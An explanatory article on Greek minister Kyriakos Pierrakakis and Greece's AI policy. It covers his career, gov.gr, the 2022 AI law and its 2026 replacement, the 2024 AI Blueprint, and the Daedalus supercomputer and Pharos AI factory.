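# Kyriakos Pierrakakis and Greece's AI policy: laws, the 2024 Blueprint and public views

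## Who is Kyriakos Pierrakakis, and what did he do before AI became his subject?

Kyriakos Pierrakakis, born in Athens in 1983, is a computer scientist and politician who has been Greece's finance minister since March 2025. Since December 2025 he has also been president of the Eurogroup, the informal body in which the finance ministers of the euro countries coordinate policy. Before becoming finance minister, he ran the education ministry and, earlier, the digital ministry, where he oversaw the building of gov.gr, the state's single website for public services.

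Several people and institutions shaped Greece's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) over the same years. Parliament passed Law 4961/2022, which set the country's first general duties for users of AI, while Pierrakakis was digital minister. A committee under the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, published a national AI plan in November 2024, when Pierrakakis was in charge of schools and universities. Accounts of his career tend to conflate these events.

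| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Research director, diaNEOsis (think tank) | 2015–2019 |
| Minister of state and digital governance | 9 July 2019 – 26 May 2023 |
| Minister for education, religious affairs and sports | 27 June 2023 – 14 March 2025 |
| Minister for the national economy and finance | since 15 March 2025 |
| President of the Eurogroup | since 12 December 2025 |

The missing month in 2023 belongs to a caretaker government between two elections.

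### From computer science to politics

Pierrakakis took his first degree in computer science at the Athens University of Economics and Business. He then earned a master's in public policy at Harvard in 2007 and another in technology and policy at MIT in 2009, according to Thessaloniki Summit's *Pierrakakis Kyriakos*, a conference biography. His later account of what a digital ministry is for seems to draw more on the two policy degrees than on the computing one.

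According to an earlier Thessaloniki Summit biography, Pierrakakis held research posts at MIT's energy policy centre and at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. He also worked as an adviser at Greece's development ministry and was on the government team that negotiated with the "troika" in 2014. The troika was the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which kept Greece solvent during its debt crisis by lending it money in return for cuts and reforms.

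At the time he belonged to PASOK, the centre-left party governing in coalition with the centre-right New Democracy. He stood for the European Parliament that year and came sixth on his list. He joined New Democracy in 2016, the year Mitsotakis became its leader. In the months before the 2019 election he took on the party's plan for the digital transformation of the state, so he had helped write the programme he brought to the ministry that July.

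The euro countries' finance ministers elected Pierrakakis president of the Eurogroup on 11 December 2025 for a term of two and a half years, according to the Council of the EU. They also made him chair of the board of governors of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' rescue fund, which provided Greece's third bailout. The fund's managing director, Gramegna (2025), announced this in *Pierre Gramegna at Eurogroup press conference, December 2025*. Becatoros (2025), in *Greek finance minister elected as Eurogroup president*, pointed out that a Greek president of the Eurogroup would have been unthinkable ten years earlier, because the country had almost dropped out of the euro.

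In June 2026, Pierrakakis told an audience at a think tank in Paris that the Eurogroup presidency "does not allow you to express your own mind", only the ministers' consensus (Institut Delors, *A Conversation with Kyriakos Pierrakakis*, 2026). What he says as Eurogroup president is therefore weaker evidence of his own opinions than what he says as a Greek minister.

### What he wrote before 2019

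Pierrakakis published few studies of technology before becoming digital minister, and the only one that can be traced is about 3D printing. *3D Printing* (Pierrakakis, Kandias and colleagues, 2014) described the technique as a "physical analog" of the internet, with the potential to disrupt traditional manufacturing as the internet had disrupted publishing and communications. It also cautioned that nobody can foresee all that a technology will do before people use it, and that the internet's own creators could not have pictured what it became. The caution has held up better than the comparison, since 3D printing has so far changed factories far less than the internet changed newspapers. Pierrakakis seems to have published no study on automation and jobs.

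His main research post was at diaNEOsis, a non-profit think tank in Athens that did much of its work on Greek public opinion while he was there. *What Greeks Believe* (2016) is a typical example. Pollsters questioned 2,500 people across the country in March and April 2015, a few months after the left-wing party Syriza came to power. Researchers then held four focus groups and put 19 of the questions to another 1,000 people in November, after a summer in which Greece had nearly left the euro. In the spring round, 73.9% wanted to stay in the euro, yet 68.4% agreed that the other euro countries had tried to subjugate Greece during the crisis. Even among people clearly in favour of the EU, 47.2% agreed. Pierrakakis was research director, but the survey was an institute project, so it is hard to judge how much of it was his own work. AI entered the series later, as a theme of *What Greeks Believe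 2024*, five years after he had left.

He looked at the same quarrel from the lenders' side in a paper with Anna Diamantopoulou, the former minister he had advised at the development ministry. In *Work Values in Politics*, Diamantopoulou and Pierrakakis (2019) examined how other member states, including Germany, Slovakia and Finland, perceived the work values of Greeks. They argued that these perceptions, and the public debates around them, damaged the design and implementation of the Greek bailouts, with political consequences across the euro area. The paper's argument doesn't involve technology, but it suggests why a Greek minister might care a good deal about his country's place in European league tables.

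### How gov.gr works

Pierrakakis's account of gov.gr is about state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out what it decides. "Digital is not about technology. It's about design," he said at the Institut Delors. He describes a state as structures, processes and people, and says nobody ever designed the processes, which piled up through one decentralised decision after another. Companies routinely redesign their procedures, but he thinks governments have hardly begun to. His examples are small, such as renewing a driving licence or enrolling a child in kindergarten.

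The old Greek system fits the description. Municipalities kept records of births, marriages and families, while the tax office, courts, insurance funds and universities each kept their own records. When one office needed a fact from another's files, it asked the citizen for a certificate. The citizen had to queue at the second office for a stamped paper and carry it back to the first.

Before gov.gr, Greece had a state portal called ERMIS. Tzigkou (2020) surveyed people about it for a thesis, and respondents were neutral on whether it suited users' needs and whether its information was appropriate. Tzigkou concluded that its technical features urgently needed to improve because the pandemic was about to push many more people online.

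Gov.gr opened in March 2020, in the first weeks of that pandemic. A typical request for a certificate now goes as follows:

1. The citizen logs in, usually with the username and password that he or she already uses to file taxes.
2. The login identifies the person by tax number, which lets the system find the matching entry in the registry that holds the record.
3. The system draws the data from that registry and produces the certificate.
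4. The certificate carries a code. Whoever receives it can enter the code online and see whether the document is genuine, so nobody needs a stamp.

The second step is what saves people from queuing, because a website without links to the registries could offer little more than forms to print.

The signed declaration is an example of the change. It is a statement, made under penalty of law, that something is true, such as where a person lives, and Greek offices ask for it constantly. Citizens used to fill in a paper form, take it with an identity card to a police station or a citizens' service centre, and sign it in front of an official, who certified the signature. On gov.gr, they log in, type the statement into a form that already contains their personal details, and confirm it with a code sent to their mobile phone. This takes a few minutes, and they can email the finished declaration to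 the office.

The declaration itself still exists, though, and the state already holds some of the facts that citizens declare. A thorough redesign would stop asking for those. The online version also requires a login, a registered phone and some confidence with both. People without them can still use the service centres, but they gain at best a shorter queue. And a stolen password is more valuable than it used to be, because one login gives access to so many services.

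Gov.gr started with roughly 500 services, many of which already existed on separate ministry sites. By June 2026 the Greek state had digitised more than 2,200, according to the statement by Pierrakakis at the top of iefimerida.gr's *Πιερρακάκης* (2026). He had left the digital ministry three years earlier, so part of that growth is his successors' work. The count also gives rarely used forms the same weight as services people need every day.

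His favourite evidence is about tax. In Paris, he said Greece reduced tax evasion by setting up an independent revenue authority and digitising payments and tax collection. He said putting card terminals into small and medium-sized businesses "worked miracles", and his point was that these terminals are not advanced technology.

### Did Greece go from last to above average?

On 1 October 2026, Pierrakakis appeared at the Athens Democracy Forum with the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman (Μπαζαίος, 2026, *Πιερρακάκης*). According to a partial transcript in Greek (Φεσσά, 2026, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*), he claimed that in four years during his time as digital minister, Greece had risen from last or next to last place to above the European average.

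Whether this is right depends on the measure. The best known is the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, which combined scores for internet connections, digital skills, business use of technology and online public services. The 2020 edition, based mostly on 2019 data, ranked Greece 27th of 28 countries, so "next to last" is accurate as a starting point. But the 2022 edition ranked Greece 25th of 27, still far from the average. That was the last edition with a ranking, and its data end well over a year before he left the ministry, so the overall index doesn't show what happened over the full four years.

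The component on public services supports the claim a little more. In 2022 Greece was above the EU average on the share of internet users who dealt with the authorities online, but still well below it on how many services citizens and businesses could complete online. Accounts of his tenure also mention a 17.5% rise in one year in the digitalisation of public services, though a country can grow fast from a low base without reaching the average.

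Measures of Greece's digital readiness have long disagreed. In a doctoral thesis on how Greece carried out the Commission's e-government strategies between 2006 and 2020, Patergiannaki noted that reports on the subject had given inconsistent results. Ministers and their critics can therefore usually each find a ranking that supports their case. Saying that Greece as a whole is digitally "above the European average" is too strong without naming the index.

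### The criticism from friendly quarters

The most useful criticism of the programme comes from a policy brief that Pouloudi, Xirogiannis and Makantasi wrote for the London School of Economics. They had no obvious reason to be hostile. Xirogiannis worked for the Greek industry federation, and Makantasi held Pierrakakis's old post as research director of diaNEOsis. They credited small, quick projects with easing front-desk work after a long stagnation. The reforms might be impressive by Greek standards, they wrote, but Greece "still lags" the EU in e-government, and many other countries were improving faster. Their main objection was to the emphasis on the front office, the part of the state that the public sees. They argued that improvements there make sense as a short-term tactic but can bring only moderate gains on their own.

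The brief draws on a longer study by Spinellis, Pouloudi and colleagues, *Intelligent modeling of e-Government initiatives in Greece* (2022), which looked at dealings between the state and businesses. They combined a history of earlier projects with fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which each link has a strength, so a researcher can change one factor and trace the effects on the others. They concluded that front-office technology matters for cutting red tape, and called the "digital bypass of bureaucracy" an effective start. The results of such a model depend on the strengths its makers give to the links, so it is better at showing the direction of an effect than its size.

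"Bypass" describes the method well, and Pierrakakis does not seem to dispute the word. In Paris he explained the EU's proposed "28th regime", an optional set of company rules alongside the 27 national ones, in a similar way, as adding one set that is simple enough to use rather than repairing the existing 27. A bypass gets results within one minister's term, which matters a great deal in a country whose public debt was 178.6% of GDP in 2017, according to the European Commission's *eGovernment in Greece* (2018). However, the old procedures remain in place and still need staff.

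He does not seem to have answered the brief directly. He talks of redesigning processes, which is a higher standard than adding new screens and close to the one his critics apply. At the Athens forum he conceded part of their case, saying in the exchange Φεσσά transcribed that governments have not yet finished even the digitisation that belonged to the previous industrial revolution.

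## What did he do about AI as digital minister and as education minister?

Pierrakakis's main act on AI was a law to regulate it, Law 4961/2022. Parliament adopted it on 27 July 2022, and all of it was in force by 1 March 2023, according to Varytimidou's *Greece adopts new legislation on emerging technologies*. He left the digital ministry less than three months later, so his successors did almost all the work of applying the law.

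Twelve articles of his ministry's bill dealt with AI. Others covered cybersecurity, connected devices, postal drones, blockchain contracts and copyright in 3D printing, the subject of his 2014 paper. The EU AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI, was two years away. EY, the consulting firm, described the Greek rules as a national framework until the Act was adopted.

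### How the 2022 law worked

Suppose a ministry in 2023 wanted an algorithm to rank housing benefit applications so that staff could deal with the most urgent ones first.

The ministry would first have needed permission from parliament. A public body could use AI to make or support a decision affecting someone's rights only if a specific legal provision expressly allowed it and included safeguards for those rights. The ministry's general power to pay benefits was not enough. Having an official sign every decision would not have removed this requirement, because the rule also covered systems that only support decisions. This was the strictest rule in the chapter, but it had large exceptions for the defence ministry, the ministry in charge of the police, the bodies those two supervise, and the national intelligence service.

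Next came the algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of what an AI system will do and whom it may harm, which the ministry had to finish before switching the system on. It had to cover:

- the purpose of the system and the public interest it serves
- its capabilities, technical features and operating parameters
- the kinds of decision it makes or supports
- the data that goes into it and comes out of it
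- the risks to the rights and interests of the people affected
- the expected benefit to society, weighed against possible harm, especially to racial, ethnic, social or age groups

The last item would probably have been the hardest. If the algorithm had learned from past awards, and elderly applicants had often sent in incomplete forms, it might rank them low for reasons unrelated to need. A careful study would catch that, but the law did not assign anyone to approve the study, and the ministry only had to announce that it had done one. The ministry still had to do any data protection assessment that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required.

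If the ministry hired a company to design or develop the system, the contract had to let the ministry study how the system worked, improve it and publish the improvements. The company had to hand over the information that the ministry owed to the public, and give up any claims that might interfere with people's right to it. But this duty to inform was subject to the rules on trade secrets, which companies usually cite when they resist disclosure. The article also covered only contracts for design or development, so a ministry that bought a finished product might have avoided it.

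The ministry then had to publish the date the system started, how it worked and what decisions it affected. Each applicant also had a right to learn, in an understandable form, the parameters behind the decision in their case. A family in 900th place would have learned that income, rent and the number of children counted, but it is less clear that they would have learned how much each counted.

Finally, the ministry had to enter the system in its register of AI systems and update the register by 1 March each year. Every public body had to keep one, but the article on registers did not require anyone to publish them.

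EFDPO's *A unified framework for emerging technologies in Greece* pointed out that the law did not define AI, leaving that to the EU. So a ministry that ranked applicants with a fixed points table in a spreadsheet could not have been sure whether any of these duties applied.

### Employers, and who enforced what

Private companies' duties began on 1 January 2023, according to Zepos & Yannopoulos' *New rules in force for the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A company that used AI in decisions about hiring, evaluation or working conditions had to inform staff and job applicants before first using it, and tell them at least the parameters behind the decisions. Digital platforms, such as delivery apps, had the same duty to their workers, even those who were self-employed. Medium-sized and large companies also had to keep a register of AI systems that profiled consumers or evaluated staff,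 and to write a policy on the ethical use of data.

The only duty in the AI chapter that carried penalties was the duty to inform workers, which the Labour Inspectorate enforced. A ministry that skipped its impact assessment broke the law but faced no fine under it. A rejected applicant could still ask a court to annul the decision, but would first have to find out that an algorithm was involved.

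The best-known Greek penalty of those years over a ministry's use of AI was based on the GDPR. In April 2024 the data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over two systems in camps for asylum seekers, one for surveillance and one that controlled who went in and out. It faulted the ministry for incomplete data protection assessments and poor cooperation. The case suggests that the older European law did more to restrain ministries than the Greek one, although one fine is weak evidence.

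### The strategy that did not appear

Four of the twelve articles set up bodies to run a "National Strategy" for AI, which Pierrakakis's ministry had not yet published. The digital minister would chair a coordinating committee that was to meet every three months. A second committee, made up of seven officials from the ministry and its agencies, would carry out the first committee's decisions. An observatory was to collect data and publish reports every January and July.

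The ministry was responsible for drafting the strategy. In 2021 the European Commission still counted Greece among the countries writing one. Pierrakakis left in May 2023 without publishing a final text. In the meantime, the government ran its AI projects under the "Digital Transformation Bible", its general digital plan for 2020–2025, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*.

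Work on the strategy then moved to the prime minister's office, where a new advisory committee started in November 2023. The OECD describes that committee's 2024 Blueprint as "the first phase of establishing a national AI strategy", so Greece was still at an early stage 18 months after Pierrakakis left the digital ministry. It is unclear how much of the ministry's own draft was kept.

The three bodies seem to have existed mainly in law. The OECD, which surveyed governments in 2024, wrote that an AI observatory "will be developed", though the 2022 law had already created one. It also used the future tense for the two committees. The OECD's list of planned coverage includes success stories but not information on how AI affects people's fundamental rights, which the 2022 law required the observatory to provide.

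### What replaced the law in 2026

Most of this is no longer in force. *AI initiatives from Greece*, the OECD's online list, includes a Law 5321/2026 that applies the EU AI Act in Greece and replaces the AI provisions of the 2022 law. The text in the Hellenic Parliament's *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689 του Ευρωπαϊκού Κοινοβουλίου και του Συμβουλίου* repeals the 2022 law's whole AI chapter, including the duties of private employers. Pierrakakis's successors at the digital ministry made this change, arguing in their explanatory report that the chapter no longer fully met the needs created by the EU AI Act.

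For the ministry with the housing benefit, the two Greek laws compare as follows:

| | Law 4961/2022 | Law 5321/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A specific legal provision, with safeguards | No such rule |
| Study of risks | Algorithmic impact assessment for every system affecting rights | Risks described in the register entry, plus the EU AI Act's own assessment where that applies |
| Telling applicants | The parameters behind each decision | Left to EU law |
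| Register | One per public body, for systems affecting rights | A single one at the digital ministry, for all AI systems in the public sector |
| Penalties for a ministry | None in the AI chapter | Warnings, reprimands and fines |

The new law strengthens supervision. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority now supervises banned practices, transparency duties and most high-risk uses, runs a single system for complaints, and can fine public bodies. The register now also covers systems that don't affect anyone's rights, and bodies that already use AI have until 31 December 2026 to declare it. The law also makes it a crime to remove the label that identifies a deepfake.

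The biggest loss is the need for a specific legal provision, which, unlike a register entry, forced a public debate before a system affected anyone. In July 2025 the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) cited that rule as a condition that public bodies had to meet on top of EU law, but a year later it was gone. There is a case for dropping it, since going to parliament for every algorithm is slow and a ministry in a hurry might ignore the rule.

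The timing makes this worse, because Greece has repealed its own duties before the EU duties meant to replace them apply. Ranking applications for public benefits is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the ministry would eventually have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants about the system. But an EU amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*), and the Greek parliamentary committee began work on the bill the next day. Until the EU duties apply, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

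The bill also moved quickly. Proto Thema (2026) reported that the public consultation would run from 21 June to 6 July, which left three days before the committee's first meeting. Parliament's Scientific Service, which gives members legal advice on bills, raised two practical problems on 15 July. It asked whether the new register is public, in which case citizens should be able to see every system, or at least the high-risk ones. It also found the bill unclear about which authorities supervise AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, so a company could get a fine annulled by arguing that the wrong authority had imposed it.

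### Schools and universities

As education minister, Pierrakakis brought a good deal of technology into schools, but little of it was AI. His main digital project was "digital tutoring" under Law 5128/2024, which offers free online lessons, with live classes for final-year pupils preparing for university entrance exams. It competes with the private cramming schools that many Greek families pay large sums to. Teachers give the lessons, so the service does not depend on AI.

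The same is true of the roughly 36,000 interactive whiteboards that the state bought with EU recovery money for classrooms from the fifth year of primary school upwards. His best-known rule about classroom technology required pupils to keep their phones in their bags from September 2024.

The OECD's country note lists a €30.1 million programme of robotics kits for schools, from kindergarten to upper secondary, among Greece's AI initiatives. The kits contain building blocks and software that children use to build something and program it. The programme is a sensible introduction to computing, but only loosely an AI initiative.

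A clearer case is the National Artificial Intelligence Competition, which started in 2024. Pupils in lower and upper secondary schools solve problems using machine learning, image recognition and language processing, and can go on to represent Greece at an international olympiad. The Institute of Educational Policy, which advises the education ministry, helped to organise the competition, but Archimedes, an AI research unit at the Athena Research Center in Athens, led it. Contests tend to attract pupils who are already keen, so the competition is weak evidence of what the average pupil learned about AI.

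Archimedes is also the main AI project connected with universities in these years. It pays for doctoral students and visiting researchers and has €21 million of EU recovery money, but it opened in 2021, two years before Pierrakakis became education minister, and research policy belonged to the development ministry. His big university reform, in March 2024, allowed foreign universities to open branches in Greece and had little to do with AI. The proposals for an AI institute and a teaching platform came from the prime minister's advisory committee.

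Chatbots became official policy in Greek schools only after Pierrakakis had left the education ministry. In September 2025, when Sofia Zacharaki was education minister, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, to bring a version for education into secondary schools. The pilot began in 20 of Greece's upper secondary schools, which number well over a thousand, and teachers received training before pupils got access.

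Teachers' unions objected that pupils might stop thinking for themselves and that a private company would gain a foothold in state schools. They also said that many school buildings needed repairs more urgently than software. Defenders of the pilot can reply that pupils use chatbots at home anyway, and that training teachers first is the careful way to start. Settling this argument would require comparing how much pupils learn in the pilot schools and in similar schools outside the pilot, not just counting accounts or training sessions.

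## What does the 2024 Blueprint propose, and what has come of it?

The High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Mitsotakis announced in October 2023, produced the "Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation". Constantinos Daskalakis, a professor of computer science at MIT, chaired the committee. The Special Secretariat of Foresight, the government's office for long-term planning, coordinated the work, and the committee published the Blueprint on 25 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Greece*. Committee members presented their recommendations to Mitsotakis the same day, according to Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024).

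Pierrakakis was education minister throughout, but the Blueprint does not name him or record any role for him. *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 authors, none of them a minister, and 30 other contributors. The team also interviewed more than 20 government officials without naming them, so he or his staff may have had a say.

The Blueprint refers to Pierrakakis's earlier work. In an appendix, the committee tells public bodies to comply with Law 4961/2022, and the pages on the courts start from plans in the digital ministry's "Digital Transformation Bible". The committee also called recent legislation on working with foreign universities promising, probably referring to his university reform.

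Most of the authors were academics. Two of them, Daskalakis and Timos Sellis, held senior posts at Archimedes, the Athens research unit behind the AI competition for schools, and another was a venture capital investor. Accenture Greece, a consulting firm, provided free support. Unsurprisingly, this group recommended a new research centre, incentives for venture investing and more data specialists in government. The recommendations may still be right, but a committee with a schoolteacher or a trade unionist on it would probably have had different priorities.

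### Method and the four areas

The committee split into four subcommittees, which met weekly. They read foreign strategies and earlier studies of Greece, talked to founders of more than 30 AI startups and representatives of the largest companies, and held over 20 meetings with officials from other European countries. They also ran two workshops with large Greek companies and surveyed 21 startups.

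The survey is the main evidence that companies care most about skilled staff. Respondents gave skilled staff an average score of 2.5 for Greece and 3.7 internationally, and scored the other six factors lower. But 21 companies is a small sample, and it is unclear from the chart whether the scores measure how much a factor matters or how good it is. The committee's list of people it consulted does not mention unions or citizens' groups, although one of its principles is that AI governance should reflect citizens' views.

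The Blueprint contains 48 numbered proposals, 18 of them about business and innovation. In that part, Daskalakis and colleagues argue that Greece trains good scientists and then loses them, citing an estimate that 11% of the European researchers with oral presentations at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, were of Greek origin. They propose faster visas for foreign specialists and simpler tax breaks for people who move to Greece. They also suggest letting AI specialists do their military service on technical projects, since conscription discourages some Greeks from coming home after studying abroad.

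The committee proposed teaching pupils about AI at three levels. All pupils would learn basic concepts, how to use AI tools and the ethical problems they raise. Those with more interest would learn programming and machine learning, and those heading for a technical degree would study the underlying mathematics. The committee also wanted trials of AI tutors before schools adopted them widely, because their effects on learning and children's wellbeing were not well understood.

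The proposals on regulation include a new supervisory authority and changes to labour law. Those on government range from tax to defence, and the best of them concerns health. Greece was planning a national system of electronic health records, and the committee argued that the state should decide how to use the data before, or at least while, paying for the system. Otherwise hospitals might digitise their files in forms that neither doctors nor researchers could use. Under the committee's guidelines, public bodies should first ask whether a problem needs AI at all, which is close to Pierrakakis's view that digital government is mainly about design.

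### The six flagship projects

The committee put six projects ahead of everything else:

1. **Data and AI strategy.** The state would catalogue its data and make more of it available, under privacy rules. A chief AI strategy officer in the prime minister's office would set priorities, and a data and AI office, probably in the digital ministry, would carry them out. Companies could test products in "sandboxes" under a regulator's supervision, or under "safe harbours", which protect them from liability if they meet certain conditions.
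2. **A research and education institute.** This would be a new graduate school and research centre for AI, with its own law and an endowment, possibly set up with a foreign university. It would also teach ethics and train managers.
3. **An AI education platform.** Experts would write courses for a central website and earn money according to how much people used them. The state would subsidise access for pupils and students, and the site would host competitions.
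4. **AI ecosystems.** Greece would bid for an EU-backed "AI factory" to give startups cheap computing power, data and advice. It would also promote its existing tax and visa incentives together.
5. **A Greek language and culture data space.** Institutions would pool good Greek texts and other cultural material, with rules on copyright, so that developers could train models on them.
6. **A global AI ethics forum and an observatory for the democratic process.** Greece would host an annual international meeting and track how AI affects democracy around the world.

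The committee supported the language project because it expected commercial models, which learn mostly from English text, to be worse at Greek and to know less about Greek life. A developer can train a finished model further on a small Greek collection, but the committee argued that what a model learns this way is often superficial. It wanted enough Greek material to include in training from the start. The committee gave no measurements of how much worse the models were in Greek, and its judgement was about the models of 2024.

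The committee gave no cost or completion date for any of the six projects. Without them, it is hard to say that a project is late, and a government can easily count a loosely related programme as delivery of one.

### Risk and safety

Nearly all the harms described in the Blueprint come from the everyday use of AI by companies, public bodies and political campaigns. The committee worried about deepfakes, disinformation and messages tailored to manipulate individual voters. It warned that hiring software can learn discrimination from past decisions, and that predictions based on police databases can entrench bias. It also discussed privacy, copyright, cyberattacks and the energy that AI consumes.

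The Blueprint uses two sets of figures on jobs that are hard to reconcile. According to the chapter on regulation, AI is expected to affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and about half of those may see lower demand, lower wages or job losses. In the chapter on education, the committee cites a Google study's estimate that AI will partly or fully displace only 6% of Greek jobs and benefit 62%. The studies measure different things, and Google sells AI, but the committee did not say which outcome the government should plan for.

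The Blueprint's main safeguard was an independent National Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Authority, which the government was to set up within a year. The authority would supervise AI systems and sandboxes and advise lawmakers. Existing regulators would keep their powers to impose penalties in their own fields. The committee also wanted trained staff who could override the decisions of automated systems in sensitive areas, such as criminal justice or health.

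The Blueprint does not discuss loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop) or catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons. It comes closest with its staff who can override decisions. The committee did use the word "existential", but to describe how important AI is to Greece's future. The defence chapter recommends AI for border protection and intelligence without discussing autonomous weapons. A small country that buys most of its AI from abroad could reasonably leave the most extreme risks to the EU, but the committee did not make that argument.

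The Blueprint called for strong protection of rights and a supervisor that would be a model for Europe, but it also advised Greece to choose the "more business-friendly end of the spectrum" when applying the EU AI Act. These aims can conflict where EU law leaves countries a choice.

The government followed only part of this advice. It gave the main supervisory role to the data protection authority instead of creating a new body. The telecoms regulator runs a centre that trains and advises the supervisors, according to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece*. Using existing bodies avoids the work of building a new one, and the data protection authority already has experience of fining ministries. But the authority now has a second large job, and the committee had wanted a supervisor whose members covered every aspect of AI. The committee had also asked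 for new legislation to spell out how algorithmic impact assessments should work, but the 2026 law dropped the Greek version of these assessments.

### Is it the national strategy?

Digital Watch's *A Blueprint for Greece’s AI Transformation* (2024) describes the 2024 Blueprint as Greece's national AI strategy, while DataGuidance calls it a policy proposal. The committee's own wording supports the second description, since it wrote of a "proposed national strategy" and recommended that the government rally around the flagship projects. OECD's *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the committee's job is to give advice and make proposals.

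The US International Trade Administration's *Greece National AI Strategy*, a guide for American exporters, makes the strongest claim. It refers to the "formal adoption" of a strategy but does not name a law, a cabinet decision or a date. No such law or decision is easy to find. One may exist, but the guide is weak evidence for it.

For now, the Blueprint is best understood as advice that the government often treats as its plan. It does not seem to oblige any minister to deliver a flagship project. Greek officials talk as if there were a national strategy, and To Vima reported that under the 2026 law an observatory is to monitor how the government carries out the "National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence". But the 2022 law also referred to a national strategy, before anyone had published one.

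The OECD lists an interministerial committee and a research lab called AI Politeia among the bodies "foreseen in the blueprint", but neither is in the Blueprint itself.

### Daedalus

Daedalus, Greece's national supercomputer, is the most expensive public project connected with the Blueprint, but it is two years older. In November 2022, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, agreed with the Greek agency GRNET to place a machine in Greece. The plan then was for more than 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion calculations per second, according to EuroHPC JU's *The way is open to building a EuroHPC world-class supercomputer in Greece* (2022). Daedalus is the part of the programme most clearly connected to Pierrakakis, because GRNET belongs to the digital ministry, which he was running at the time, although his successors handled the tender and construction.

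The ministry opened the tender in June 2024 with a budget of €41.9 million, according to Protothema's *How Super-Computer Daedalus will Transform our Lives* (2024). About 65% of the money was to come from the EU's recovery fund. The chosen site was the technology park in Lavrio, a former mining town south-east of Athens.

GRNET signed the supply contract with the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise on 26 March 2025. By then the planned computing power had risen to 89 petaflops, about 150 times that of ARIS, the existing national machine, according to Amyna News' *Greece Unveils DAEDALUS, a Supercomputer Beast!* (2025). The newspaper Naftemporiki put the total budget at €58.9 million. That is €17 million more than the earlier figure, but not necessarily an overrun, because it includes VAT and may also cover work on the site.

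Daedalus has been delayed. The committee had expected it to be ready in 2025, and the contract set a target of about a year, or spring 2026. In March 2026 the machine was fully assembled but still undergoing checks at the manufacturer's factory in the Czech Republic, with installation due that summer. It contains more than 2,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to ANA-MPA's *DAEDALUS* (2026). That is enough for a good deal of scientific work and for adapting existing models to Greek, but the leading AI companies train their models on far more.

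In June 2026, Daedalus entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 31st place, according to EuroHPC JU's *Two new EuroHPC systems join TOP500* (2026). It came 23rd on a companion list for energy efficiency. The promise when the contract was signed had been a top-20 place on both lists. Euro2day's *Double International Recognition for the Greek Supercomputer “DAIDALOS”* still described it as a machine "to be installed" in Lavrio, so the ranking does not show that any Greek researcher could use it.

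When parliament passed the AI law in July, Daedalus was "set to launch soon", according to iefimerida's *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law*. It is unclear whether Daedalus has started operating since.

### Pharos

Pharos is the Greek AI factory, a centre that gives companies and researchers computing power and help with AI. It has a budget of €30 million, half from EuroHPC and half from national funds, and was due to run for 36 months from March 2025, according to the Athena Research Center. It focuses on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability.

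The committee suggested these same fields for an AI factory, which makes Pharos the closest match between its advice and what the government did. It is less certain how much the advice mattered. The OECD dates Pharos to 2024, and the committee published its report only five weeks before the end of that year, so work on the bid was probably well under way by then. Committee members may have influenced the bid before the report came out.

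The bigger problem is the timetable. Pharos was designed around Daedalus, but by July 2026 about 16 of its 36 months had passed and Daedalus was not yet running. Pharos can still advise companies, train people and arrange access to supercomputers elsewhere in Europe. But a startup that joined for cheap computing power in Greece would have had to wait, and unless someone extends the programme, Pharos will have Daedalus for much less than three years. Pharos could fairly be judged by how many companies it has helped build something they could not have built otherwise.

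### The other flagship projects

The government has made some progress on data and strategy. *AI initiatives from Greece* records that a 2025 law, 5188/2025, set rules for sharing public-sector data, and the 2026 law provides for a sandbox. EU law required much of this anyway, so the progress isn't all due to the Blueprint. A Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance now coordinates AI policy. Judging by its name, it combines work that the committee wanted to divide between a strategist close to the prime minister and a more technical office. That could make coordination easier, but a special secretary may find it harder than an adviser to the prime minister would to get data from another ministry.

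The research institute and the education platform had neither a start date nor a budget when the OECD listed them after the Blueprint came out. It is unclear whether either has moved forward since. The committee meant the platform to offer Greek courses from many authors and to serve adults as well as pupils, so the ChatGPT pilot in schools is not that platform.

There is related work on the Greek language, but no clear sign of the data space itself. Greek research centres and the digital ministry take part in two EU projects, LLMs4EU and LLM Bridge, which aim to make open language models better at Greek and easier for small companies to use. Pharos also works on language. Dimitris Papastergiou, the digital minister, has pointed to partnerships with the French AI company Mistral and with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Such deals might produce good Greek products sooner than a data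 space would, but a shared collection of texts would help every developer, including small Greek ones.

There is no clear evidence that the government has set up either the ethics forum or the observatory for democracy. The observatory in the 2026 law is a different body, meant to monitor Greece's own AI strategy, whereas the committee wanted one that would study AI's effects on democracy worldwide.

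OpenCouncil, a useful project outside the flagship ones, started in 2025. It turns recordings of municipal council meetings into searchable transcripts and summaries, and alerts residents when their council discusses something that affects them. A person checks every transcript. It operates in 14 municipalities with about 1.2 million residents, according to *AI initiatives from Greece*. The committee had hoped that AI would help citizens follow and influence public decisions, and OpenCouncil is a modest working example, though nothing suggests that the Blueprint led to it.

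Outside assessments have been fairly uncritical. The OECD described the plans without evaluating them. The International Trade Administration sees Greece moving from plans to "practical implementation", but it writes for American companies seeking business there. Much of its evidence is private investment, such as Microsoft's €976 million for three data centres and Google's reported plans to spend up to €2.2 billion by 2030.

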